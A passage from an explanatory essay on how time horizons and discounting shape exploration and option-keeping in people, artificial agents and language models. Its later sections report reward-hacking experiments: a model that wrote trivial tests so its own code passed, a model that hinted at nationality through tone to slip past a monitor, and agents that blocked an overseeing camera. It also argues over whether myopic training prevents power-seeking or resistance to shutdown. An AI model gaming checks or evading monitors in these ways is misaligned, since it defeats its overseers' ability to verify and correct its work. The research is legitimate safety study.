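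Later studies replicated the basic effect but found that it depends on the setting. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms paid 3 points on average and doors could disappear, players still switched about four times in the last ten clicks. When the rooms paid 1, 3 or 5 points on average, players found the better rooms and let more of the other doors disappear, typically ending with one to three doors, compared with four to six when the rooms were equally good. With only eight people in each group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that people keep surplus options mainly when they cannot tell which ones are better.

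Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, replaced the rooms with slot machines in three imaginary casinos. The 63 students heard rumours that the machines in one casino paid less the longer a player stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third paid the same. In fact, staying longer did not change the payout in any casino. In the casino with supposedly stable machines, students switched 5.5 times when the machines were permanent and 8.9 times when they could close. The threat of closure had a much larger effect when students believed that machines paid less the longer they stayed.

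Neth and colleagues argue that this sensitivity makes sense. A foraging animal that exhausts one patch of food needs another, so keeping alternatives available is useful in many natural environments. People may bring the same habit to a game where it only costs them money.

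## Trying something new when few rounds remain

Shin and Ariely's players kept saving doors in their last ten clicks, when they had almost no time left to use them. The time remaining also matters when an agent decides whether to try something unfamiliar. A diner who orders an unknown dish gives up a reliable meal tonight and may find a dish worth ordering on later visits, but on the last night of a holiday there are no later visits. Researchers call trying a less familiar choice *exploration* and taking the one that looks best *exploitation*. Exploring is like buying an option, because the agent gives up some reward now and can switch to the new choice later if the trial goes well.

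### One trial of an unknown choice

Suppose a known choice gives an average reward of 0.6 per round. An unknown choice gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its chance of success never changes, but the agent knows only that this chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The unknown choice therefore gives 0.5 on average, so trying it once lowers the expected reward for that round by 0.1.

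After s successes and f failures, the agent should expect the next try to succeed with probability (s+1)/(s+f+2). One success raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 2/3, which is 0.067 better than the known choice. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent goes back to the known choice. Since a success has probability 1/2, the trial gains an average of 0.033 in each later round. It breaks even when three rounds remain after it. If there is no end date, it breaks even when γ/(1−γ) is 3, so γ is 0.75.

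These thresholds assume that the agent tries the new option once and then sticks with one choice, but it can keep watching the results. After one success and one failure, the new option's expected payoff is back to 1/2, so an agent that has switched should return to the known choice. After two successes, the expected payoff is 3/4. The first trial therefore also lets the agent make further trials, which it can stop if they go badly.

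| Rounds left after the first trial | Net gain, one trial only | Net gain, further trials allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 1 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| 2 | −0.033 | −0.017 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.141 |

The agent still needs three whole rounds after the trial, but by then it now comes out ahead instead of breaking even. With no end date, the break-even γ falls from 0.75 to about 0.68.

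### The Gittins index

With several unknown choices, working out the best plan directly soon becomes impractical because each added choice multiplies the number of possible situations. John Gittins and David Jones showed in the 1970s that an agent can instead give each choice its own score, now called the *Gittins index*, and always take the choice with the highest one. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines the index as the known payoff per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it and trying the uncertain choice. (A "bandit" here is a slot machine, the standard example of an uncertain choice.) The index equals the choice's average payoff plus a bonus for what the agent may learn.

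The bonus comes from the agent's ability to play for longer when the choice is good. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) explain in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* that the index is, equivalently, the highest discounted reward per discounted round that the agent can get by playing the choice and stopping when it likes. For the unknown choice above, an agent with γ = 0.9 that stops at the first failure gets 0.677 per discounted round, compared with the average payoff of 0.5. The best stopping rule tolerates some failures and gets 0.703.

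*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) tabulates the index for three discount factors. Its tables list discounted totals, which must be multiplied by 1−γ to give payoffs per round. The values for the unknown choice are below, and the second column gives the known payoff at which a single trial breaks even, (3−γ)/(6−3γ).

| γ | Break-even payoff, one trial only | Gittins index | Bonus over the average of 0.5 |
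|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.203 |

The bonus shrinks as γ falls and reaches zero at γ = 0, because an agent that counts only the current round has no use for information. Further trials add almost nothing at γ = 0.5 but account for about a third of the bonus at γ = 0.9. They can also determine whether exploring is worthwhile. If the known choice yields 0.7, one success is not enough to justify switching, so a single trial is never worthwhile, however patient the agent is. But an agent that can keep trying should start exploring once γ is close to 0.9.

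The bonus also shrinks as evidence accumulates. At γ = 0.9, the index is 0.635 for a choice with one success and one failure, 0.568 for one with four of each, and 0.537 for one with nine of each, although all three have an expected payoff of 0.5. A patient agent can therefore prefer an untried choice to one with a higher expected payoff. For example, a choice with 19 successes and 9 failures has an expected payoff of 0.667, but its index at γ = 0.9 is 0.691, slightly below the 0.703 of an untried choice. At γ = 0.5, the indices are 0.672 and 0.559, so an impatient agent should stay with the proven choice.

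Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a proof that the index never falls as γ rises. They also report that an agent following the index eventually settles on one choice for good, which may not be the best one. If the better choice fails a few times early on, the agent may never return to it, because the chance of finding out that it is better no longer justifies the reward given up by trying it.

The proof that the index gives the best plan requires a constant discount factor and no end date. Edwards notes that an agent facing a fixed end needs a separate index for each number of rounds left. For the unknown choice, these are 0.500 with one round left (the trial itself), 0.556 with two, 0.616 with four and 0.652 with six. The effective horizon approximates these values well. With no end date, the index is 0.559 for an agent with an effective horizon of two rounds (γ = 0.5) and 0.621 for one with an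 effective horizon of four (γ = 0.75).

With several unknown choices and a fixed number of rounds, always picking the choice with the highest index is no longer exactly optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a case where, under the index rule, the second of two choices is picked if its expected payoff exceeds about 0.082, but the best plan is to pick it only above about 0.116. In simulations with two choices and few rounds, however, the two strategies performed almost identically.

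### People with one choice left or six

To test whether people explore less when they have less time, an experiment has to vary only the horizon. This is hard because in most games people choose the better option more often and so learn more about it, which makes a preference for high payoffs difficult to separate from a preference for information.

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, solved this with their Horizon Task. Players choose between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and can see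 from the start how many there will be. The first free choice is the one that matters, because what the player has seen by then is the same in short and long games.

An agent with one choice left cannot use anything it learns from that choice, but an agent with six choices left should lean towards the machine it has seen less often. In the experiment, 31 students each played 320 games, and most of them behaved like this. When the less familiar machine had paid 8 points less than the other in the dictated plays, players facing six choices still picked it half the time. Of the 30 players in the analysis, 25 gave more weight to information when they had six choices than when they had one.

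They did not play optimally, though. Their bonus for information was larger than an ideal player's. Their choices also became noisier in long games, depending less on which machine had paid more, and 28 of the 30 showed this pattern. An ideal player's choices contain no noise at any horizon. The usual explanation is that acting somewhat at random is an easy way to explore for someone who cannot work out the correct bonus. It may also compensate for a wrong bonus.

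Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from several studies in which 1,392 people played about 169,000 games of the task. Both effects appeared again. They also tested whether the extra noise is really random, or whether people follow rules that the standard statistical model is too simple to detect. To do this, they trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If people followed hidden rules in long games, the networks should have closed much of the gap in predictability between long and short games.

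| Prediction method | Correct, one choice left | Correct, six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, average, player unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks, average, player known | 81.9% | 75.9% |

They closed little of the gap. A gap also appeared in people's first games, so it does not depend on practice, although the figures are rough because that test set contained only about 140 games. Luo and colleagues point out that the networks had no data on where players were looking or how bored they were, and some of the apparent noise may come from such causes.

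Within long games, choices became easier to predict as the rounds ran out. This fits the idea that people explore less towards the end, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of first choices. By the later rounds, players have usually found the better machine and stay with it, which makes their choices predictable whatever their reasons. Even the last choice of a long game was less predictable than the single choice of a short one. This doesn't necessarily mean that people kept exploring when it was pointless, because the network predicted later rounds from only the four dictated plays, while players had seen up to five more results.

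A person's general impatience has a less clear effect. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared play in the Horizon Task with answers to a 27-item questionnaire on delayed rewards. People who discounted more steeply leaned less towards the unfamiliar machine, but the noise in their choices was unrelated to discounting. The first result resembles the falling bonus in the table of Gittins indices, though a dislike of uncertainty among impatient people would explain it better than a lower value of information. The relationship came mainly from the short games, where information has no later use and patience should make no difference. Each game is also so short that even someone who discounts steeply from month to month has little reason to discount within it.

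### Artificial agents with different discount functions

Experimenters can set an artificial agent's discount function directly. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that did this in AIXIjs, a web-based platform for simulating learning agents. At every step the agent can take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. If it leaves the path early, it has to start again. The agent knows this in advance, so the experiment measures its willingness to wait, not how much it values information.

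Over 200 steps, agents with γ of 0.4 or less always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. Agents with γ of 0.6 or more always followed the path and collected 33,000. At γ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two.

Lamont and colleagues consider these results consistent with theory. The direction is right, but the threshold is too high. Following the path is worth 1000γ⁵/(1−γ⁶) and taking the small rewards is worth 4/(1−γ), so the break-even γ is about 0.36. At γ = 0.5 the path is worth roughly four times as much as the small rewards, so the agent should have followed it. The likely cause is its planning method, which estimates the value of each move from 10,000 sampled futures. Many of these leave the path before the reward, so the agent underestimates the path's value. An agent that plans imperfectly can therefore behave as if it discounted more steeply than it does.

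Two other discount functions produced behaviour that no constant γ would. Under hyperbolic discounting, which creates present bias, one agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and set out on the path at the next step, but it never set out. Here too, an exact planner would do this only with much steeper discounting than the agent had. Under power discounting, the effective horizon grows as the agent gets older. This agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then followed the path occasionally, and finally followed it all the time, for a total of 15,412. An exact planner would have followed the path from the start, because even then a reward on the sixth step kept about 16% of its weight.

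### Language models

Most tests of exploration in language models measure *regret*, the reward a player loses over a whole game by not always taking the best choice. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared several models with standard algorithms on games with three and five choices. One version of the instructions told the model to explore, and the other stated only the general goal. *DORA Explorer* (2026) used games where each choice succeeds or fails, as in the example above. Some of its players followed a schedule that made their choices less random as the game went on, which can produce the right pattern even if the model ignores how many rounds remain. Total regret doesn't show whether a model accounts for the remaining rounds either, because a model that explores too little at the start can lose as much as one that explores too long.

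Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. The models they studied in detail did worse at exploitation than a simple linear regression, even with aids such as summaries of past results. Reasoning models were more promising but often too slow or expensive to use. The models were more helpful at exploration when there were very many possible choices with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest which ones to try. All of these models are now well behind the best available. But weakness at exploitation also reduces the value of exploring, because an agent that often misreads its results gains less from each trial and so needs more remaining rounds to make exploring worthwhile.

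*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the Horizon Task to test Llama models and Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. It measured how well the models predicted human choices, and how often Centaur picked the better machine when it played by itself, depending on the horizon and the number of rounds left. As the title suggests, Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants. Even a perfect imitation of people would not play optimally, because it would copy their oversized bonus for information and the noise in their choices.

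## How short are the horizons of current AI systems?

In the Horizon Task, the experimenters decide how many choices a player has left. For an AI system, "horizon" can refer to four different things:

- The *training discount factor* is the γ that developers apply to rewards during reinforcement learning.
- The *episode length* is the number of steps in one training attempt. Nothing that happens after the last step affects the total reward.
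- The *task length* is the length of the longest tasks that the system completes fairly reliably, usually expressed as the time a skilled person would need for them.
- *Measured patience* is how steeply the system appears to discount when it chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

Developers choose the discount factor and the episode length, but researchers have to measure task length and patience in the finished system. A system can have a long horizon by one of these measures and a short one by another. For example, a language model trained without discounting on maths problems that each take a few hundred words may still prefer a larger sum of money in five years to a smaller sum sooner. An agent trained with γ = 0 can complete a task of many steps if something else guides it through them.

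The length of the horizon also depends on what counts as a step. In language models, a step may be a single token (a word or part of a word) or a whole answer. A γ of 0.99 per step gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is roughly a paragraph if each step is a token and 100 answers if each step is an answer.

### Discounting in the training of language models

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) point out in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that people who trained agents in simulated environments often copied the large discount factors used in research on Atari video games. For language models, the usual baseline is no discounting (γ = 1). *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard set-up for problems with checkable answers. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the only reward for correctness is a 1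 or a 0 at the end. With γ = 1, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns as much as one after 50.

This means training does not discount later rewards up to a fixed cutoff. In these experiments, the cutoff was 786 tokens per answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 2,048 on the harder MATH set.

Outsiders often cannot tell how the largest developers train their models. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on the company's Gemini models but say they cannot share some proprietary details of the training procedure.

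Some researchers do discount rewards to get shorter answers. In the method of *Learning to Reason Efficiently*, a correct answer after K reasoning tokens receives a reward of γᴷ instead of 1, while rewards for correct formatting stay undiscounted. Suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability 80% and could spend another 100 tokens checking it. Checking keeps open the option of correcting the answer, but the extra tokens reduce the reward for being right. At γ = 0.999, checking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being right above 88.4%. At γ = 0.9999, the threshold is 80.8%, and without discounting any improvement is enough.

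The experiments compared discounted and undiscounted training on the same models:

| Model and problems | Correct, undiscounted | Correct, discounted | Average tokens, undiscounted | Average tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

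Answers became 13 to 22% shorter with practically the same accuracy. The accuracy matches partly because the researchers reported the γ that gave the shortest answers among those that did at least as well as undiscounted training on the training problems. Steeper discounting shortened answers further but could make them less accurate. If the model changed too quickly, it could learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason, so the method also penalises large changes from a recent version of the model.

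Many developers instead subtract a small penalty for every token. In this setting, where the reward comes only at the end, this has nearly the same effect as mild discounting. A developer who reports γ = 1 but penalises long answers therefore still trains the model to be somewhat impatient. But this is impatience to finish an answer, and is not evidence of how the model will compare sums of money a year apart.

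### Why designers shorten horizons on purpose

A short horizon can also improve an agent's results when its model of the world is poor. If a forecast has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step, a forecast ten steps ahead has only a 35% chance of being correct. If acting on a wrong forecast yields no reward on average, the agent should discount the predicted reward as it would under a 10% hazard rate per step.

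Lefebvre and Durand split the agent's loss into two parts. The *bias* is what the agent would lose by planning with a low γ even if its model were perfect, and the *variance* is what it loses because the model is wrong. Lowering γ tends to raise the bias and reduce the variance. Above the Blackwell discount factor the bias is zero, so raising γ further can only add errors.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (2025), studies outside events that an agent cannot influence, such as the arrival of patients at a hospital during a pandemic. It derives an upper limit on the loss from forecasting these events badly. The limit is the product of the forecasting error, a measure of how much the events matter to the agent, and γ/(1−γ). The last factor is 0 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and the measure of how much the events matter never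 falls as γ rises. For the same forecasting error, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore raises the limit at least elevenfold, though the actual loss may be much smaller. The best discount factor may also differ between situations if some outside events are easier to forecast than others.

Partial observation has a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent saw less. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was as good as any higher value, because an agent that cannot see where its actions have taken it can only pick the action with the best average reward. As the first section described, having several courses of action brings no gain if one has to choose before telling them apart.

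They also trained agents on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. They tried five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents for each combination. Without noise, the agents with γ = 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, some agents with lower values did better than those with 0.98, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These are small problems, and neither paper tests language models. But many practical systems use γ = 0, usually because data are scarce. A film recommender, for instance, loses little by ignoring later rewards if today's recommendation hardly affects what viewers will want tomorrow.

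Lengthening a horizon a little can also do harm even when the agent's model is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91, the highest possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91. The two-step agent sees an attractive reward on the second step but not the large loss on the third, which the one-step agent avoids by luck.

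### Myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues shorten the horizon for a different reason, to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, and the early steps look harmless and bring reward only later. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards has no reason to prepare such a hack.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), reinforces each action only by

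immediate reward + approval.

This is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. It replaces the foresight that the agent would otherwise learn from the consequences of its actions. If the approval equals the best total reward still obtainable after the action, the agent behaves like a perfectly patient one. If it equals what a human expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could produce anything like Move 37, the surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.

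A "step" here can be long. In the two experiments with language models, one step is a complete response, which can have up to 4,096 tokens in the coding experiment. The training is therefore myopic only from one response to the next.

**Writing code and its tests.** In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. A second model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality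 tests. (The prompt told both models to be bad programmers, since Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

In the loan application task, the model first summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The model with ordinary training scored more, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance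 fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same.

One experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the first as well.

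Blocking the camera keeps open the option to score again. Suppose pushing a box straight in takes 5 steps, while blocking the camera first lets the agent score at steps 12 and 18. If we ignore the small penalty per step, blocking gives a higher discounted reward when γ⁷ + γ¹³ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.93. An agent that does not discount but has a fixed end date would need a horizon of at least 18 steps to prefer blocking.

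The researchers varied the hard end date from one step ahead to the full 50 steps of an episode. With accurate approval, agents that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the view took two or three boxes, agents started doing it only at longer horizons, as the break-even rule predicts for a gain that takes more work and arrives later. Without any approval, agents with very short horizons did not solve the task. Agents with noisy approval also needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, they could do so at some horizon without blocking the camera.

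Farquhar and colleagues left a fourth experiment out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, for example by signalling through their opening bids, but never did so consistently, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

The results depend on the overseer judging actions before their consequences are known. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though its training was still formally myopic. Judging actions by their outcomes brings back the long horizon that γ = 0 was supposed to remove.

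In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA removes a training incentive for multi-step hacks, but this does not show that the resulting system is safe.

### Patience in choices about money

Researchers estimate a language model's patience with questions from behavioural economics, because developers do not set it directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. For example, if that sum is $1,250 at 12 months, the model gives money a year away a weight of 0.8 relative to money now.

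The weights at different delays form a discount curve. With a constant discount factor, a weight of 0.8 after one year implies a weight of 0.33 after five. With a hyperbolic curve, where the weight after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt), the same one-year weight implies 0.44 after five. A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while a constant discount factor fitted them poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better.

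Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the models' discount curves suggests present bias, as in people, but doesn't by itself support that conclusion, because a hyperbolic curve with a large discount parameter k is very steep. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only models that answered more consistently.

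Some models seem more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between earlier and later sums. People typically have a discount rate, k, of about 0.013 per day, which means a payment loses half its value if it is delayed by 77 days. The models had rates below 0.005, so halving the value took a delay of more than 200 days. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present but one with 8 billion more patient.

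Other tests of small models give less orderly results. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting, then fitted the probability that a model would wait. If a model discounts at all, the extra payment needed to make it wait should rise with the delay. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, it fell, a pattern that no discount factor between 0 and 1 produces. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, though it hardly discounted over short delays.

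Instructions can change the answers too. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller sum soon and 20 cents four weeks from now. Each model had to name the first question at which it would wait for the 20 cents. The researchers told it to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others, and compared the discount factors implied by its answers. These could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33.

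Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, came close to this. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, and others answered almost at random. The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. However, the scale cannot identify a very patient model, because even the top score of 0.95 per four weeks compounds to only about 0.51 over a year.

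### Deadlines, and patience inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested horizons in the strict sense, meaning the last date that counts. They offered a model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and specified when the results would matter. If that deadline is one to five years away, the ten-year payment comes too late and is worth nothing. A version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first still chose the later payment 47 to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

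Of the 30 models compared, only those from the leading developers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models seem to have used a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines. Respecting a deadline therefore depends partly on ability. A weak model may choose a reward that comes too late because it has not processed the deadline, which can look like patience.

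The same researchers looked for the source of these preferences inside the small Qwen model. Several methods pointed to its middle and upper layers. A simple classifier using the activity in one layer could tell short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2% accuracy. The choice became distinct at the markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. Adding a suitable vector to the model's internal activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger interventions made the text worse. The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so they are not dedicated to these preferences.

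### What hypothetical choices can show

The money in these experiments is imaginary, so the model does not wait for it, cannot spend it and loses nothing by choosing badly. Its answers may reflect what people write about money more than anything that guides its own actions. They are still relevant to financial advice, because a model that does not account for a deadline in a questionnaire may also fail to account for a client's deadline.

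They give much less evidence about whether an agent will give up reward now to keep an option for later. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow their stated preferences in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time, but they were again only stating a choice. A closer test would resemble the AIXIjs experiment in the previous section, where the agent had to forgo rewards of 4 at every step to reach a reward of 1,000. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say they have not yet studied agents that act over many turns.

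### Why task length does not measure patience

To measure task length, evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks and find the length at which an AI system succeeds in, say, half of its attempts. The result depends heavily on reliability. Suppose a task fails if the system makes a single uncorrected mistake. With a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, the system completes half of 69-step tasks. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it completes half of 693-step tasks. Its task length has grown tenfold without any change in how it values later rewards.

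A system may finish work that takes a person a day much faster, so the figure in human hours also doesn't measure how long the system waits for a reward. And a system can complete long tasks without giving any weight to future rewards. An agent trained with MONA and ideal approval would follow the best plan through a task of any length with γ = 0.

Task length affects what an option is worth to an agent. If a system has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it has only a 37% chance of reaching a gain 100 steps away, so it should discount that gain as if it faced a hazard rate of 1% per step. As systems become more reliable, options with distant gains become more valuable to them, even if their patience stays the same.

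## Does a short horizon remove the reason to gather power or resist shutdown?

An AI system that gives weight only to the next few minutes seems to have little use for power that takes months to acquire. Some AI safety researchers therefore see a short horizon as a safeguard that could work even if a system's goals are not what its developers intended. The argument has three premises:

- The system counts only near rewards.
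- Power, or continued operation, pays back later than that.
- Nothing else makes the system act as if it cared about later rewards.

If all three are true, the system does worse by spending resources to gain power or by resisting shutdown, as the agent whose last step was 7 did worse by keeping the option in the worked example. But each premise can fail, and the second is less likely to hold as systems become more capable.

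### Whether the system counts only near rewards

Myopic training, such as Farquhar and colleagues' MONA, does not guarantee that the trained system cares only about the immediate future. Many of its critics and defenders agree that it is not especially likely to produce short-sighted goals, though they disagree about its benefits.

The critics start from an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives for taking action a in state s. A developer could instead train a patient agent, with discount factor γ, on the reward

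M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state).

If the agent always takes the most approved action afterwards, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the discounted approval at the next. The discounted total of rewards from any action onwards is then M(s, a), so the patient agent ranks its actions as the overseer does. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the overseer's approval is 9 for building a workshop and 10 for then selling the furniture made there, which ends the task. The patient agent's reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for building and 10 for selling, so its discounted total from building onwards is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals the overseer's approval for building.

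Planning ahead helps in both myopic and non-myopic training. If the overseer rates actions by their distant consequences, a myopically trained agent may do best by predicting those consequences itself. Either kind of training could therefore produce a system with long-term goals.

The equivalence assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training. If it can raise its reward at some later step, patient training reinforces everything that leads up to that step, while myopic training reinforces only the interference. Critics reply that an agent is unlikely to find a way to do this by accident. One that does find a way probably already wanted to interfere, and by then the training method matters less.

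Defenders of myopic training argue mainly that it limits the damage from an overseer's mistakes. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan the best one, because a patient agent will go to great lengths to exploit it, whereas a small error in approval affects only the action that the overseer misjudged. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each move would not have approved.

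Agents with random approvals also have no general tendency to seek more choices. In the earlier example, an agent can either move immediately to one of two end states or wait and then choose from three. With random rewards, 60% of very patient agents would wait. If the approval for each of the three first moves were random instead, the agent would wait only a third of the time.

Critics answer that useful approvals are far from random. Suppose an overseer approves of whatever seems likely to bring in more berries. If tools, land and influence bring in berries, the agent learns to acquire them. The overseer can refuse to approve of a takeover, but a developer who can recognise one could also penalise it in ordinary training. The disagreement depends on whether people can judge actions without predicting their results. If they can't, myopic training mostly moves the long-term planning from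 the agent to the overseer.

A separate argument is that training tends to produce short-sighted goals anyway. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems whose goal is whatever training selects for, such as a high reward. A system with a hidden long-term goal could score equally well, but it would have to keep reasoning that a good score now serves its goal later. That reasoning adds nothing to the score, so training may gradually remove it and leave a system that pursues the score for its own sake.

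A July 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog points out that a model may value its grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Good behaviour in training doesn't show which kind of model a developer has.

Redwood Research describes a test that could separate systems that want only their current reward from those with long-term goals. Developers give the system real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A system that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers not to deploy it afterwards, while one with long-term goals should decline to do so. The test works only if the system believes the offer is real. If developers train the system whenever it fails the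 test, it may simply learn to distrust them.

A short-sighted goal may also not last. A system that wants a high reward now has no reason to make sure it wants the same thing tomorrow, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. Redwood Research therefore thinks that long-term goals are somewhat likely to win out if the system reflects on what it wants. This is a conjecture about future systems that no experiment has tested yet.

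A system that cares only about its own reward still has to form a belief about when that reward arrives. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode may be part of one conversation or span many. A system that expects its reward after an hour's work probably cannot seize lasting power in time. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, the same wish for reward gives it a horizon of months.

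### Whether power pays back too late

The second premise compares the horizon with the payback period, which greater capability can shorten. In the worked example, keeping the option cost 1 and brought a gain of 0.3 per step after a delay of 5 steps. If a more capable agent could start collecting the same gain after 1 step, the payback period would fall from 8 steps to 4 without discounting, and from 12 steps to 5 with discounting at γ = 0.9.

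| Agent's last step | Break-even γ, delay of 5 | Break-even γ, delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none (the option always loses) | none |
| 4 | none | 0.928 |
| 7 | none | 0.813 |
| 8 | 0.972 | 0.800 |
| 12 | 0.899 | 0.778 |
| no end | 0.859 | 0.769 |

An agent that stops after step 7 could never make up the loss with the longer delay. With the shorter delay and the same horizon, it comes out 1.1 ahead if it does not discount.

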